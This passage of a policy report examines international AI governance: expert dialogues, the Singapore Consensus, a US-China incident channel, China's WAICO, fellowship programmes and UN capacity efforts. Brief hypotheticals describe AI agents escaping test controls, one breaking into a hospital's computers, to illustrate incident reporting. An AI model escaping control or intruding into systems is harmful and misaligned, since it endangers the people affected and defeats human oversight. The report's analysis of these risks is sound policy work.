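| Create a body to coordinate national authorities (Venice, September 2024) | Ten institutes and government offices formed the International Network that November | Weak: governments had announced the plan in May, before Venice |
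| Make developers demonstrate safety to their government (Venice) | A US order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release | Weak: the order is voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing |
| Report incidents and plan for emergencies (Venice) | The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 | Similar content, but neither announcement mentions the scientists |

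No official text seems to give an IDAIS statement as the reason for a decision. The statements may still have mattered by changing what American officials could assume about Chinese scientists. Before 2023, an official could assume that these scientists regarded talk of AI escaping human control as a Western preoccupation, or as a pretext for holding China back. That became harder after Yao and other senior Chinese scientists signed a warning about this risk in Beijing. However, their signatures are only weak evidence of the Chinese government's views.

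### The Singapore Consensus

The IDAIS scientists wrote mainly about what governments should do. A meeting in Singapore in April 2025 took up the easier question of what safety researchers should work on. Singapore's government hosted it alongside ICLR, a large machine learning conference that had already brought many of the researchers to the city. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

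A committee that included Bengio, Russell, Xue and Max Tegmark prepared a draft, and participants commented on it before and during the meeting. Singapore published the result on 8 May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It records points of broad agreement, which is a looser test than a vote. It is also easier to agree on than a treaty, because listing a topic for study doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

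The document divides the field into three areas, on the principle that each should catch what the others miss. Take an AI agent that helps to run an electricity grid:

- **Risk assessment** covers how to find out what the agent could do, such as whether it could black out a city, and how reliable the tests are.
- **Development** covers how to specify what the operators want, build an agent that does it, and verify that it does.
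- **Control** covers what happens after the agent is running, such as how to monitor it, shut it down, and make the grid robust enough to survive a failure.

The document's most useful idea for governments is that rivals can share some of this research without losing an advantage. For instance, a method for monitoring agents makes everyone safer if everyone uses it. Other safety research is harder to share, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a good test for biological weapons knowledge may contain some of that knowledge. The document gives competitors a reason to look for research they can share, but each government will decide differently what that includes.

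It is difficult to trace any funding to the list. Its clearest result is the second edition in 2026, which shows that scientists wanted to continue the exercise but not that anyone did the research. A call for proposals that cited the list, or a project with both a Chinese and a Western funder, would be much better evidence. Singapore's testing institute leads exercises in the International Network, where institutes put some of the list's priorities into practice. The network has no Chinese member, so the Chinese scientists who helped set those priorities are not represented there.

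### Geneva, 2024: two delegations with different subjects

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Technology officials from the White House and State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also calls the meeting a mismatch.

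That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society describes this as the only concrete AI understanding the two countries had reached at the time of its writing. It is also the best candidate for a result of track-two talks, since Brookings and Tsinghua had by then been discussing AI and unintended escalation for five years. However, the United States had already committed to human control of nuclear decisions in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so Biden conceded nothing in Lima. The experts may have helped persuade Beijing, but the public record does not show whether they did.

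The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed. The Brookings talks continued through the change of government, but they could not replace the Geneva channel because academics cannot guarantee that a government will respond when contacted.

### The September 2026 agreement

The two governments agreed to resume talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but details were scarce for months. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel drew on his experience as an American diplomat to warn that earlier efforts had turned into "energetic airings of grievances". He also noted a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

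On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. This avoided the subject that had divided the Geneva delegations. It also left out the concession China most wanted, so Beijing presumably saw some value in the alerts themselves.

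Trump and Xi approved the idea within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The governments created a dialogue on risks and benefits, scheduled its next exchange for November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, though neither announcement defines what counts as an incident.

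The one obvious difference is the name, which the White House gives as the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government as the AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text did not include this claim. The name is a minor matter, but the discrepancy is a good reason to be careful with any agreement that only one side has described.

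The value of the channel depends on what each government would gain from using it. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, and officials in Beijing cannot tell whether this is an accident or an attack. The United States would want to call to say it was an accident, but a country that had attacked would say the same, so the call alone proves little. The call would be more convincing if the Americans also handed over something an attacker would keep secret, such as the means of shutting the agent down.

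Governments have less reason to report AI incidents that stay within their own borders. If a Chinese model escaped its controls in a Shenzhen laboratory and engineers stopped it within an hour, American officials would learn a lot from a report, but China would gain little from sending one and would reveal what its models can do. Unless the two governments agree in advance on which incidents they must report, each is likely to report only those the other would discover anyway.

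*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, cited people close to the China-US AI talks and listed what remained to be decided: which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report. It also called for more countries to have a say. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that Washington might move slowly and that California could try cooperation first. A state can exchange expertise with Chinese institutions but cannot commit the federal government to an alert system.

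### November in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

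Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI concerned weapons, and is known from Bessent's account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying they agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. These are very different commitments. If a general orders an attack and a drone then chooses its own targets, the second is met but the first is not.

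Either version is broader than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but neither would be easy to verify. An outsider can see that a drone hit a building without knowing whether a person approved the strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the new understanding would work.

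It is less clear what happened to the dialogue itself. On 24 November, a caption on Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due that month. Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be more ambitious than discussing alerts, because it concerns what companies may do at home and because Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that might constrain AI at the Shenzhen summit.

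The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That seems right so far, because the new restrictions did not stop the meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

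### Whether expert talks prepared the ground

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that they did. The Venice statement included incident reporting two years before the presidents agreed to such reporting. After the May summit, Chinese experts proposed that the new dialogue cover communication about incidents, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. People who had met for years in track-two talks could also explain the problem to their governments quickly when asked.

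There is stronger evidence that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model moved the two governments to talk. According to officials cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), alarm in both capitals had prompted discussions about an emergency channel before Trump went to Beijing. A person involved in the handover from Biden to Trump recalled urging the new team to continue the Geneva dialogue and finding little interest. The expert talks continued throughout that period, so they alone can't explain why the administration changed its mind in 2026. The agent incidents of that summer then gave both governments another reason to act.

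Hotlines were also familiar. Governments have used them since the Cold War, and a senior American official compared the proposed channel to others the two countries already had. The proposal came through Bessent's trade talks rather than through the technology officials who had run the Geneva meeting.

The experts therefore probably did not cause the agreement, though they may have made it easier to reach. They could contribute more in the next stage, because the presidents left almost every technical question open. If the two governments publish a scale for the severity of incidents, comparing it with what track-two participants proposed beforehand would test the experts' influence better than any evidence available now.

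### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

While it negotiated with Washington, China was also founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, as Tanner and colleagues report. Its planned headquarters is in Shanghai, and any sovereign state may join. Its stated purpose is to widen access to AI, help countries that lack AI capacity build it, and close what Chinese officials call the global intelligence gap.

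Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other AI governance bodies and texts. They gave each between 0 and 1 for its emphasis on various principles, and calculated:

**Orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)**

The EU's AI Act scored −2, the G7's Hiroshima process −1.5, the UN's panel and Dialogue 0, and WAICO +2. Because the formula adds three principles and subtracts only two, a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO. WAICO's score is still some way from that, but closer to it than to 0.

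Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines open membership, no test of political values and an agenda centred on development. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua, and they scored WAICO on China's own description of it, so their conclusion is evidence of what China is offering rather than of what members will get. They gave WAICO one point out of five for having a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership, the joint lowest score. They wrote in June 2026, and the July agreement presumably settled some of these questions. The most important is probably who funds WAICO, since the funders will have a large say in what it does.

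Supporters of WAICO can point to a gap in help for countries with little AI capacity. Of the eight Western-led bodies and texts in the comparison, six scored zero out of two for their emphasis on the global divide in AI, and the other two scored one. Governments at the UN ranked capacity building first, but the UN has no new money to provide it. If WAICO trained 50 engineers in a country that has five, or gave its universities access to computers, that country would be better able to judge AI systems from anywhere, including China. With two offers instead of one, its government could also bargain for better terms.

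The argument against WAICO is that it divides the field. If WAICO's tests differ from the International Network's, countries cannot rely on each other's results, and companies have to pass both. Poorer governments have few officials who understand AI, and each new forum takes up more of their time. Guey and colleagues themselves interpret WAICO as competitive regime creation, a term political scientists use when dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones.

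Like China, the United States has started its own international group. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths, and the group had 24 signatories by the following summer. At the group's June 2026 summit, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. Western governments also kept China out of the G7 process and the network of institutes, so they have weak grounds for objecting when China starts its own initiative.

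Both readings could be correct, since an organisation can train engineers well while teaching them standards that fit only one country's products. It would do less harm if it used existing test methods and published its results in a form other evaluators could check. China has at least some interest in compatible methods, because its developers want to sell in countries that have not joined.

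## Training programmes and the supply of people

Small groups of experts wrote the EU's code of practice and the International AI Safety Report, so the programmes that train people for such jobs matter more than their size suggests. Most of these programmes are in rich countries, where specialists are already easiest to find.

### From an online course to a job in Washington

BlueDot Impact, which started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, runs free introductory courses online. According to BlueDot, a student typically reads for two or three hours a week, then discusses the material for two hours with about eight other people and an expert. The part-time version takes five weeks, and the intensive version covers the same material in five days, with each taking about 25 hours in total. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* describes a course for engineers, lawyers, diplomats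 and others who want to test their interest in the field.

Research fellowships take far fewer people and pay them. Fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre that moved from Oxford to London in 2025, spend three months on a supervised project of their choice. Opportunities for Youth (2026) lists four stages of selection for the Washington fellowship: a written application, a test of abstract reasoning, a paid work test, and interviews with reference checks. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the centre received 18,000 applications that year and took 81 fellows, or about one for every 220 applications. ERA in Cambridge and MATS in Berkeley also run research fellowships, and MATS focuses more on technical work.

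GovAI added a second track in summer 2026 for people with experience in areas such as communications, fundraising or management. In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows spend two weeks choosing a project and ten weeks carrying it out, with weekly seminars. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, Britain's AI Security Institute proposed some of the projects, so a government body can get help from the programme before it hires anyone.

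The Horizon Fellowship puts people directly into policy jobs. An advertisement on the jobs site Rise gives the 2026 timetable. From January to March, fellows studied part-time how the US federal government works, how to write a policy memo, and what people disagree about in AI and biosecurity policy. They then looked for a host with Horizon's help and started work in the summer. Horizon funds each fellow for one or two years, according to Rutgers University's advice to its students. Talos offers a comparable route into European policy.

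The table compares the three programmes. The pay figures come from GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* and the grants database Grantable. The others come from the organisations' publications and advertisements, including BlueDot Impact's *About us* and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

| | BlueDot courses | GovAI fellowship | Horizon Fellowship |
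|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | About 25 hours | Three months | One or two years for most fellows |
| **Size** | Over 10,000 people so far | 81 fellows in 2025, about 100 planned for 2026 | 35 fellows in 2026 |
| **Pay** | None, but the course is free | £12,000 in London | $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows |
| **Published outcome** | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | About 60% in longer-term AI governance roles a year later | Over 90% move to full-time policy and government roles |

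UN bodies mostly train people who already hold public posts. UNESCO, for example, has offered judges an online course on AI and the rule of law. GovAI has begun similar training for Americans. Sixteen people completed its twelve-week remote policy course in 2025, and GovAI planned a round for congressional and executive-branch staff in autumn 2026.

### Where graduates go

GovAI's alumni have joined several of the organisations behind the efforts described so far, including the Institute for Law & AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS talks. Others went to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the US Senate. GovAI's 60% figure covers jobs in companies as well as in government, so a ministry cannot use it to estimate how many recruits it will get.

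BlueDot's 25%, from a version of its homepage, is harder to interpret. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024. If a quarter of them found impactful roles, that would be about 875 people from a single year, compared with roughly 50 from GovAI's 2025 fellows if its 60% rate holds for them. It seems more likely that BlueDot counts many kinds of job as impactful, or that the rate comes from a smaller group of graduates, than that BlueDot supplies a large part of the field.

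The Horizon Institute for Public Service says it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with a placement rate of 100%. But Horizon pays the fellows, so a congressional office that accepts one gets a specialist for free. The share who move into full-time policy and government roles after Horizon stops paying, 90%, is more informative, though it partly reflects who applies, since people who compete for a year in Washington generally want to work in policy already.

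Author lists in international reports are of limited help because they normally give people's current employers, not their past fellowships.

### As far as the OECD

The best-documented route from a fellowship to an intergovernmental body is GovAI's Research Scholar programme, which offers one-year posts. GovAI supported 15 scholars in 2025 and lends some of its people to public institutions. Two of them were seconded to the OECD to support its Strategic Foresight Unit, which studies how future developments might affect policy. GovAI and the OECD also surveyed experts on thresholds for advanced AI systems, the levels of capability or risk at which a developer should take extra precautions. The experts generally agreed that several groups should set the thresholds together.

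GovAI's report does not name an OECD document that the secondees drafted or changed. Of the five steps in the first section, the survey fits evidence gathering. It might have influenced later drafting, but showing this would require an OECD text that used the findings.

GovAI was much more directly involved in the EU's code of practice. Markus Anderljung, one of its senior researchers, was a vice-chair for the rules on systemic risk. But he took part as a GovAI staff member, so his role is better evidence about research centres than about fellowships.

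Students can contribute to a published text much sooner if their own programme produces it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy and research group, runs an AI policy clinic and publishes an index of AI policy in over 120 countries. CAIDP has published a testimonial from a spring 2026 graduate who was a named researcher on the index's next edition. But governments did not commission the index and need not respond to it.

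### Forty jobs or ten

Programmes report how many graduates found relevant jobs, but a funder needs to know how many would have found them anyway. Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people and 40 of them enter policy jobs. The programme also tracks the 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place, and 30 of those enter policy jobs too.

**Effect = fellows' rate − near-miss applicants' rate = 40% − 30% = 10 percentage points**

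The programme therefore accounts for about 10 of the 40 jobs. If each place costs $30,000, the programme spends $3 million, which is $75,000 for each graduate in a policy job but $300,000 for each person who would not otherwise have had one.

Even the 10 is uncertain with groups of this size. The usual margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be zero. A study would need about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect. GovAI would take roughly four years to reach that number at its current size.

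The comparison has other problems. Near-miss applicants are presumably a little weaker on average than those admitted, which makes the programme look better than it is. Some will get into another fellowship, which makes the programme look worse than it is. A programme could avoid the first problem by drawing lots among borderline applicants.

Competition for jobs is harder to deal with. If an institute would fill all ten of its vacancies anyway, a fellowship can help its own graduates get those jobs without adding anyone to the field. The benefit would then be better hires, which placement rates do not measure. GovAI argues that expertise is scarce in the institutions that need it, especially government bodies. If vacancies do go unfilled for lack of good candidates, placements are closer to a net gain.

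Researchers have used near-miss comparisons to evaluate other kinds of training. In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared American scientists on either side of the cut-off for a grant. Those who received one published about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20%. The applicants were all researchers already, and most would have kept publishing without the grant. Many people who apply for AI governance fellowships would probably also continue their work without one.

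GovAI does not give a comparison group for its 60% figure, and neither do BlueDot and Horizon for the rates they advertise. GovAI is well placed to produce one, because it scores thousands of applicants through several tests and has just built its first full database of alumni careers. Looking up what happened to a few hundred people who reached the final interviews would cost very little relative to its budget.

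### A few donors

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. The institutional funders it lists are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund depends mainly on Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also financing Horizon, whose fellows were working on AI in Congress and federal agencies.

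These donors are particularly worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and critics object that the donors are choosing who shapes the rules. They can do this without giving anyone instructions. If they mainly fund fellowships on biological weapons and loss of control, someone who cares about those subjects gets three paid months and a network of contacts, while someone who cares about discrimination by welfare agencies has to find another way into the field. When the European Commission later looks for people qualified to draft a code, it finds more experts on biological weapons than on discrimination.

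Critics also point to the donors' financial interests. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic employs some of GovAI's graduates. This is unlikely to affect a particular fellow's research, but a government that relies on such programmes for staff should at least know about the connection.

The programmes have reasonable replies to part of this criticism. GovAI's fellows choose their own projects, and its researchers published work in 2025 on jobs, public opinion and the cost of data centres. Horizon fellows work for their host office, which can turn down any candidate. Entry is also more open than the programmes' elite image suggests. GovAI's Washington fellowship has no strict degree requirements, Horizon says it values ability and knowledge more than formal credentials, and BlueDot's courses are free. Anyone who dislikes the donors' priorities can fund a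 rival programme, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which has a stronger focus on rights, also trains people.

These replies are good evidence that donors do not dictate what fellows write. They do little to address the concern about who enters the field, because donors influence that by deciding which programmes exist and how many places they have. University connections add to the problem. GovAI developed in Oxford, and BlueDot and ERA in Cambridge, so people who already know somebody there are more likely to hear about a fellowship and to understand what the selectors want.

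Adding funders would probably help more than imposing stricter rules on existing ones. Governments are the obvious candidates, since they hire many of the graduates but contribute little to their training.

### Places outside rich countries

BlueDot's courses are open to anyone with a good internet connection and enough English. The next steps, fellowships and policy jobs, are much harder to reach from Nairobi or Dhaka. GovAI's Washington fellowship required applicants to already have permission to work in the United States. Its London fellowship sponsors three-month visas and helps with travel, but GovAI warns that applicants may have to wait in the country where they apply. Horizon funds jobs in American policy.

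Some programmes are closer to the people who need them. ILINA, based in Nairobi, trains African researchers to work on AI governance and safety. The Global Center on AI Governance runs an African hub on AI safety, peace and security as well as its educational work. United Nations University's AI network offers training and capacity building, and the university reports that 72% of the network's members come from the Global South. But these efforts seem small compared with the need. Kenya's AI safety institute helped write and mark tasks in the joint tests but had no documented role in running the models, so it may need more people who know how to run them.

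Training people abroad can also backfire. If a Kenyan engineer takes a fellowship in London and stays to work for a think tank, Kenya loses an engineer even though the programme records a success. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests training people at local universities with incentives to stay, and encouraging experts who have emigrated to help from abroad.

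### The UN's network and fund

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a capacity development network and a global fund for AI in *Governing AI for Humanity*. The network would link UN-affiliated training centres, according to Silicon Republic's *UN AI body*. The fund would provide basic skills, data and computing power to countries that lack them, so that they can adapt AI to their own needs.

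Governments then asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to pay for this. His July 2025 report found that 59% of UN member states, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. It sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". A country in the lowest tier has unreliable electricity and internet access, little usable data and hardly any specialists. To reach the next tier, it would write a national strategy and set up a national AI centre, which would train people, manage shared computers and take part in international standards work. Private investors could expect only poor returns there, so the money would have to come from the country's own budget, philanthropy or aid.

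The network is the more advanced of the two. Saudi Arabia and Kenya took up the idea at the UN, and the network started work in Geneva on 5 July 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026) counts nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries. Institutions from Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya, Senegal and elsewhere signed the cooperation framework. The signatories include no American or British institutions, although GovAI, BlueDot and Horizon are based in those two countries.

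The network's members plan to share what they already have. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that the German foreign ministry nominated, lists expertise, computing capacity, datasets, models and training materials (HIIG, 2026). Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* also mentions contributions in kind. Relying on existing resources let the network start without waiting for a fund, but a centre can withdraw a donated course or computer when its budget shrinks.

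HIIG says the network is still setting up its structures. The Chinese centre, at Fudan University in Shanghai, says it led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of the operating rules. That gives China some early influence, as the lead institutes had in the joint tests, though other members can presumably still change the rules.

António Guterres asked for $3 billion for the fund in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026, which the United Nations published. An equal split among the 118 countries that the advisory body found outside every major AI initiative would give each about $25 million, or roughly two years of GovAI's spending. That money would also have to pay for data and computing power. On 1 July, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres promised proposals on capacity "soon", and in Shanghai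 later that month he said the same about recommendations for the fund. The proposals and recommendations do not seem to have appeared by early December. There is no clear public record of any money pledged to the fund or spent by it, while BlueDot has already raised $71 million.

Guterres is now leaving office after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical moment for global AI governance. The fund is especially at risk because it is still a proposal, so a new Secretary-General could drop it without closing anything down.

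In November the UN's scientific panel published a brief on capacity building. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's argument that, besides computing power, models and large numbers of trained people, a country needs relevant data, effective institutions and people who can evaluate AI systems in local languages. Sending 500 officials on a course is an easy target for a government to meet. A better test of the training is whether any of them can then check a supplier's claims about a chatbot in Wolof.

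Some money may come from outside the fund. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began carrying out their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries in October. The initiative's figures are also fundraising targets. Because it started in only five countries, the two organisations could collect the same data in similar countries that have to wait and compare the two groups, much as a fellowship could compare its fellows with the applicants who just missed a place.

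## Why some efforts spread and others stall

An international agreement, unlike a fellowship, has no natural comparison group, because nobody can observe a world in which the OECD never wrote its AI Principles. The next best method is comparing efforts with one another.

| Effort | Convened by | Drafted by | Adopted by | Time to first product | Best evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD AI Principles and definition** | OECD digital policy committee | Expert group, then government delegates | 42 governments | 12 months | Definition in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty |
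| **Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)** | Canada and France | Expert working groups | No regular route | 18 months before work began | No clear case |
| **Hiroshima company reports** | G7 | OECD staff with outside experts | OECD, at the G7's request | 15 months from code to questionnaire | 25 reports, which nobody checks |
| **HUDERIA** | Council of Europe | Turing Institute, then governments | Council of Europe committee | 38 months | Training and a pilot in Ukraine |
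| **EU code of practice** | European Commission | 13 independent experts | Commission and national representatives | 9 months | Checklist for supervising signatories |
| **International AI Safety Report** | United Kingdom | Bengio and his writers | No formal adoption | 6 months | Source for the Singapore Consensus |
| **International Network** | Ten institutes and government offices | Institute staff | Members | 20 months to first guidance | None documented yet |
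| **UN scientific panel** | General Assembly | 40 appointed experts | No formal adoption | 10 months | Too early to judge |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | General Assembly | Two co-chairs | No vote | 12 months | None documented |
| **Singapore Consensus** | Singapore's government | Committee of scientists | Participants, informally | Weeks after the meeting | Second edition in 2026 |
| **US-China incident channel** | The two governments | Officials | Presidents Trump and Xi | Agreed within a week, but no working channel on record | None yet |

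The times are only roughly comparable because they start from different kinds of events. For example, HUDERIA's 38 months run from the Turing Institute's proposal, while the OECD's 12 months run from the decision to form an expert group. The comparison omits training programmes because they supply people rather than a text or method, and it omits China's WAICO because it has no product on record.

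How quickly a document comes out is a poor predictor of whether it will be used. The Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus came out quickly partly because no government had to approve the wording, but that also leaves governments free to ignore them. The OECD got 42 governments to agree and was still fairly quick.

### Six possible conditions

The cases suggest six conditions that might help an effort spread. A case counts against a condition if the effort met it and stalled anyway, or spread without it.

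A narrow technical task gives governments less to disagree about. *AI safety concerns transcend borders* (LaRivee, 2024) advised the network of institutes, days before its first meeting, to concentrate on methods and stay out of contentious policy debates. The OECD's very short definition of an AI system fits this advice, since both the EU and the Council of Europe adopted most of it. The OECD Principles are a counterexample, because they are very broad but the G20 welcomed a version of them within five weeks.

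Their breadth may even have helped them collect signatures. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that every G20 member supports "fairness" in AI. The EU's version leads it to ban some facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity. A narrow task probably helps more with tracing use than with collecting signatures. It also doesn't keep politics out. LaRivee hoped that a technical mandate might let Chinese experts take part, but two years later the network still has no Chinese member.

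When a body has asked for a product, somebody is waiting to adopt it. The OECD's committee commissioned its expert group and approved a text within weeks of the group's last meeting, while GPAI's experts wrote reports that no ministry had to answer. But officials who request a product may still prefer a weak one. The Council of Europe's committee asked for a usable method, HUDERIA, and then removed the formula, the risk levels and the instructions to stop. UNESCO had similar trouble getting countries to follow through. Roberts and colleagues report that by March 2023 fewer than a quarter of the countries behind its 2021 recommendation had worked with it on the accompanying policy tools.

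Funded secretariats have a mixed record. OECD staff kept the Hiroshima code going after Japan's G7 presidency ended, and probably no one else would have done so. But GPAI also had a secretariat, and Guey and colleagues gave GPAI four points out of five for how fully it was set up, the same score as the OECD Principles. Staff can keep a process going when governments want its results, but they can't do much when governments aren't interested.

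The EU's code is the strongest evidence for having few drafters and many commenters. The UN Global Dialogue had an even better ratio, with two co-chairs and 1,500 submissions, but it had no draft for people to change and has no documented effect. The condition for an effort to spread should therefore probably be few drafters and a published draft.

Some efforts also depend on things that only certain people control. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that a small number of firms control the main chokepoints in advanced AI, which are computing power, cloud services, and the development and release of models. The network's institutes had the access they needed for their joint tests because they chose models that anyone could download, and they finished three exercises in nine months. When Britain's institute needed unreleased models, a request from the White House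 was enough to put its access in doubt. The Hiroshima reports depend on companies answering a questionnaire, and those companies control all the information it covers but have little reason to reveal anything awkward.

Control can also disappear with a change of government. Chesterman cites a January 2025 US rule that restricted exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it.

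The last condition is a law or contract that refers to the result. For example, the AI Act lets companies rely on the EU's code to show compliance, and fewer would probably have signed it otherwise. The OECD Principles spread without such a law. The EU and the Council of Europe later used the Principles' definition in legislation partly because other governments already used it, so a legal reference can also result from an effort's spread.

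### Eleven cases and 64 combinations

None of the six conditions passes cleanly, and even if one did, the table could not prove that it matters. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and eleven cases can show at most eleven of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. The EU's code had a commissioning body, a staff, a small drafting team and a law behind it, so we cannot tell from its success which of these mattered. The list may also omit the most important condition. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks scientific panels lose authority and decline when scientific credibility and political legitimacy fall out of balance, and that balance is hard to score as yes or no.

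The sample is also biased towards efforts that lasted long enough to leave records. Guey and colleagues cite an inventory of more than a hundred AI governance institutions, and most of them have been studied far less than these eleven. Suppose eight out of ten surviving efforts had a funded secretariat, and so did 16 out of 20 efforts that ended. The rate is 80% in both groups, so the secretariats made no visible difference, but someone who looked only at the survivors could conclude that they helped.

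Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) record in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the G7 rejected it in 2019 after an American veto, and that negotiations then moved to the OECD. If the proposal had not been revived as GPAI, it would have been one of the failures missing from the table.

### The cost of more members

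An arrangement that works for ten members may not work for 193. If every member has to keep its methods or promises compatible with every other member's, the number of pairs to keep aligned is

**Pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2**

where *n* is the number of members. The network of institutes has ten, which makes 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. The UN has 193, which makes 193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528. The UN's membership is about 19 times as large, but it has about 412 times as many pairs. An eleventh institute would add ten pairs to the network, while a 194th country would add 193 to the UN.

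The number of pairs of countries is an upper limit on the work of reaching agreement. Singapore and Kenya have to agree on how to score a Kiswahili test, but most pairs of UN members will never discuss AI with each other. Trade negotiations give a rough idea of how the actual work grows. According to Cihon and colleagues, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks took about 11 times as long, which is a larger increase than in membership (about 6.6 times) but much smaller than in the number of pairs (45 times). Some of the extra time was due to the later round's wider agenda.

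Organisations can avoid most of these pairs by changing who deals with whom.

| Arrangement for 193 members | Links to maintain |
|---|---|
| Every pair deals directly | 18,528 |
| Five regional groups, each with one representative | 3,639 |
| A core of ten, with one contact point for everyone else | 228 |
| One member acts as a hub | 192 |

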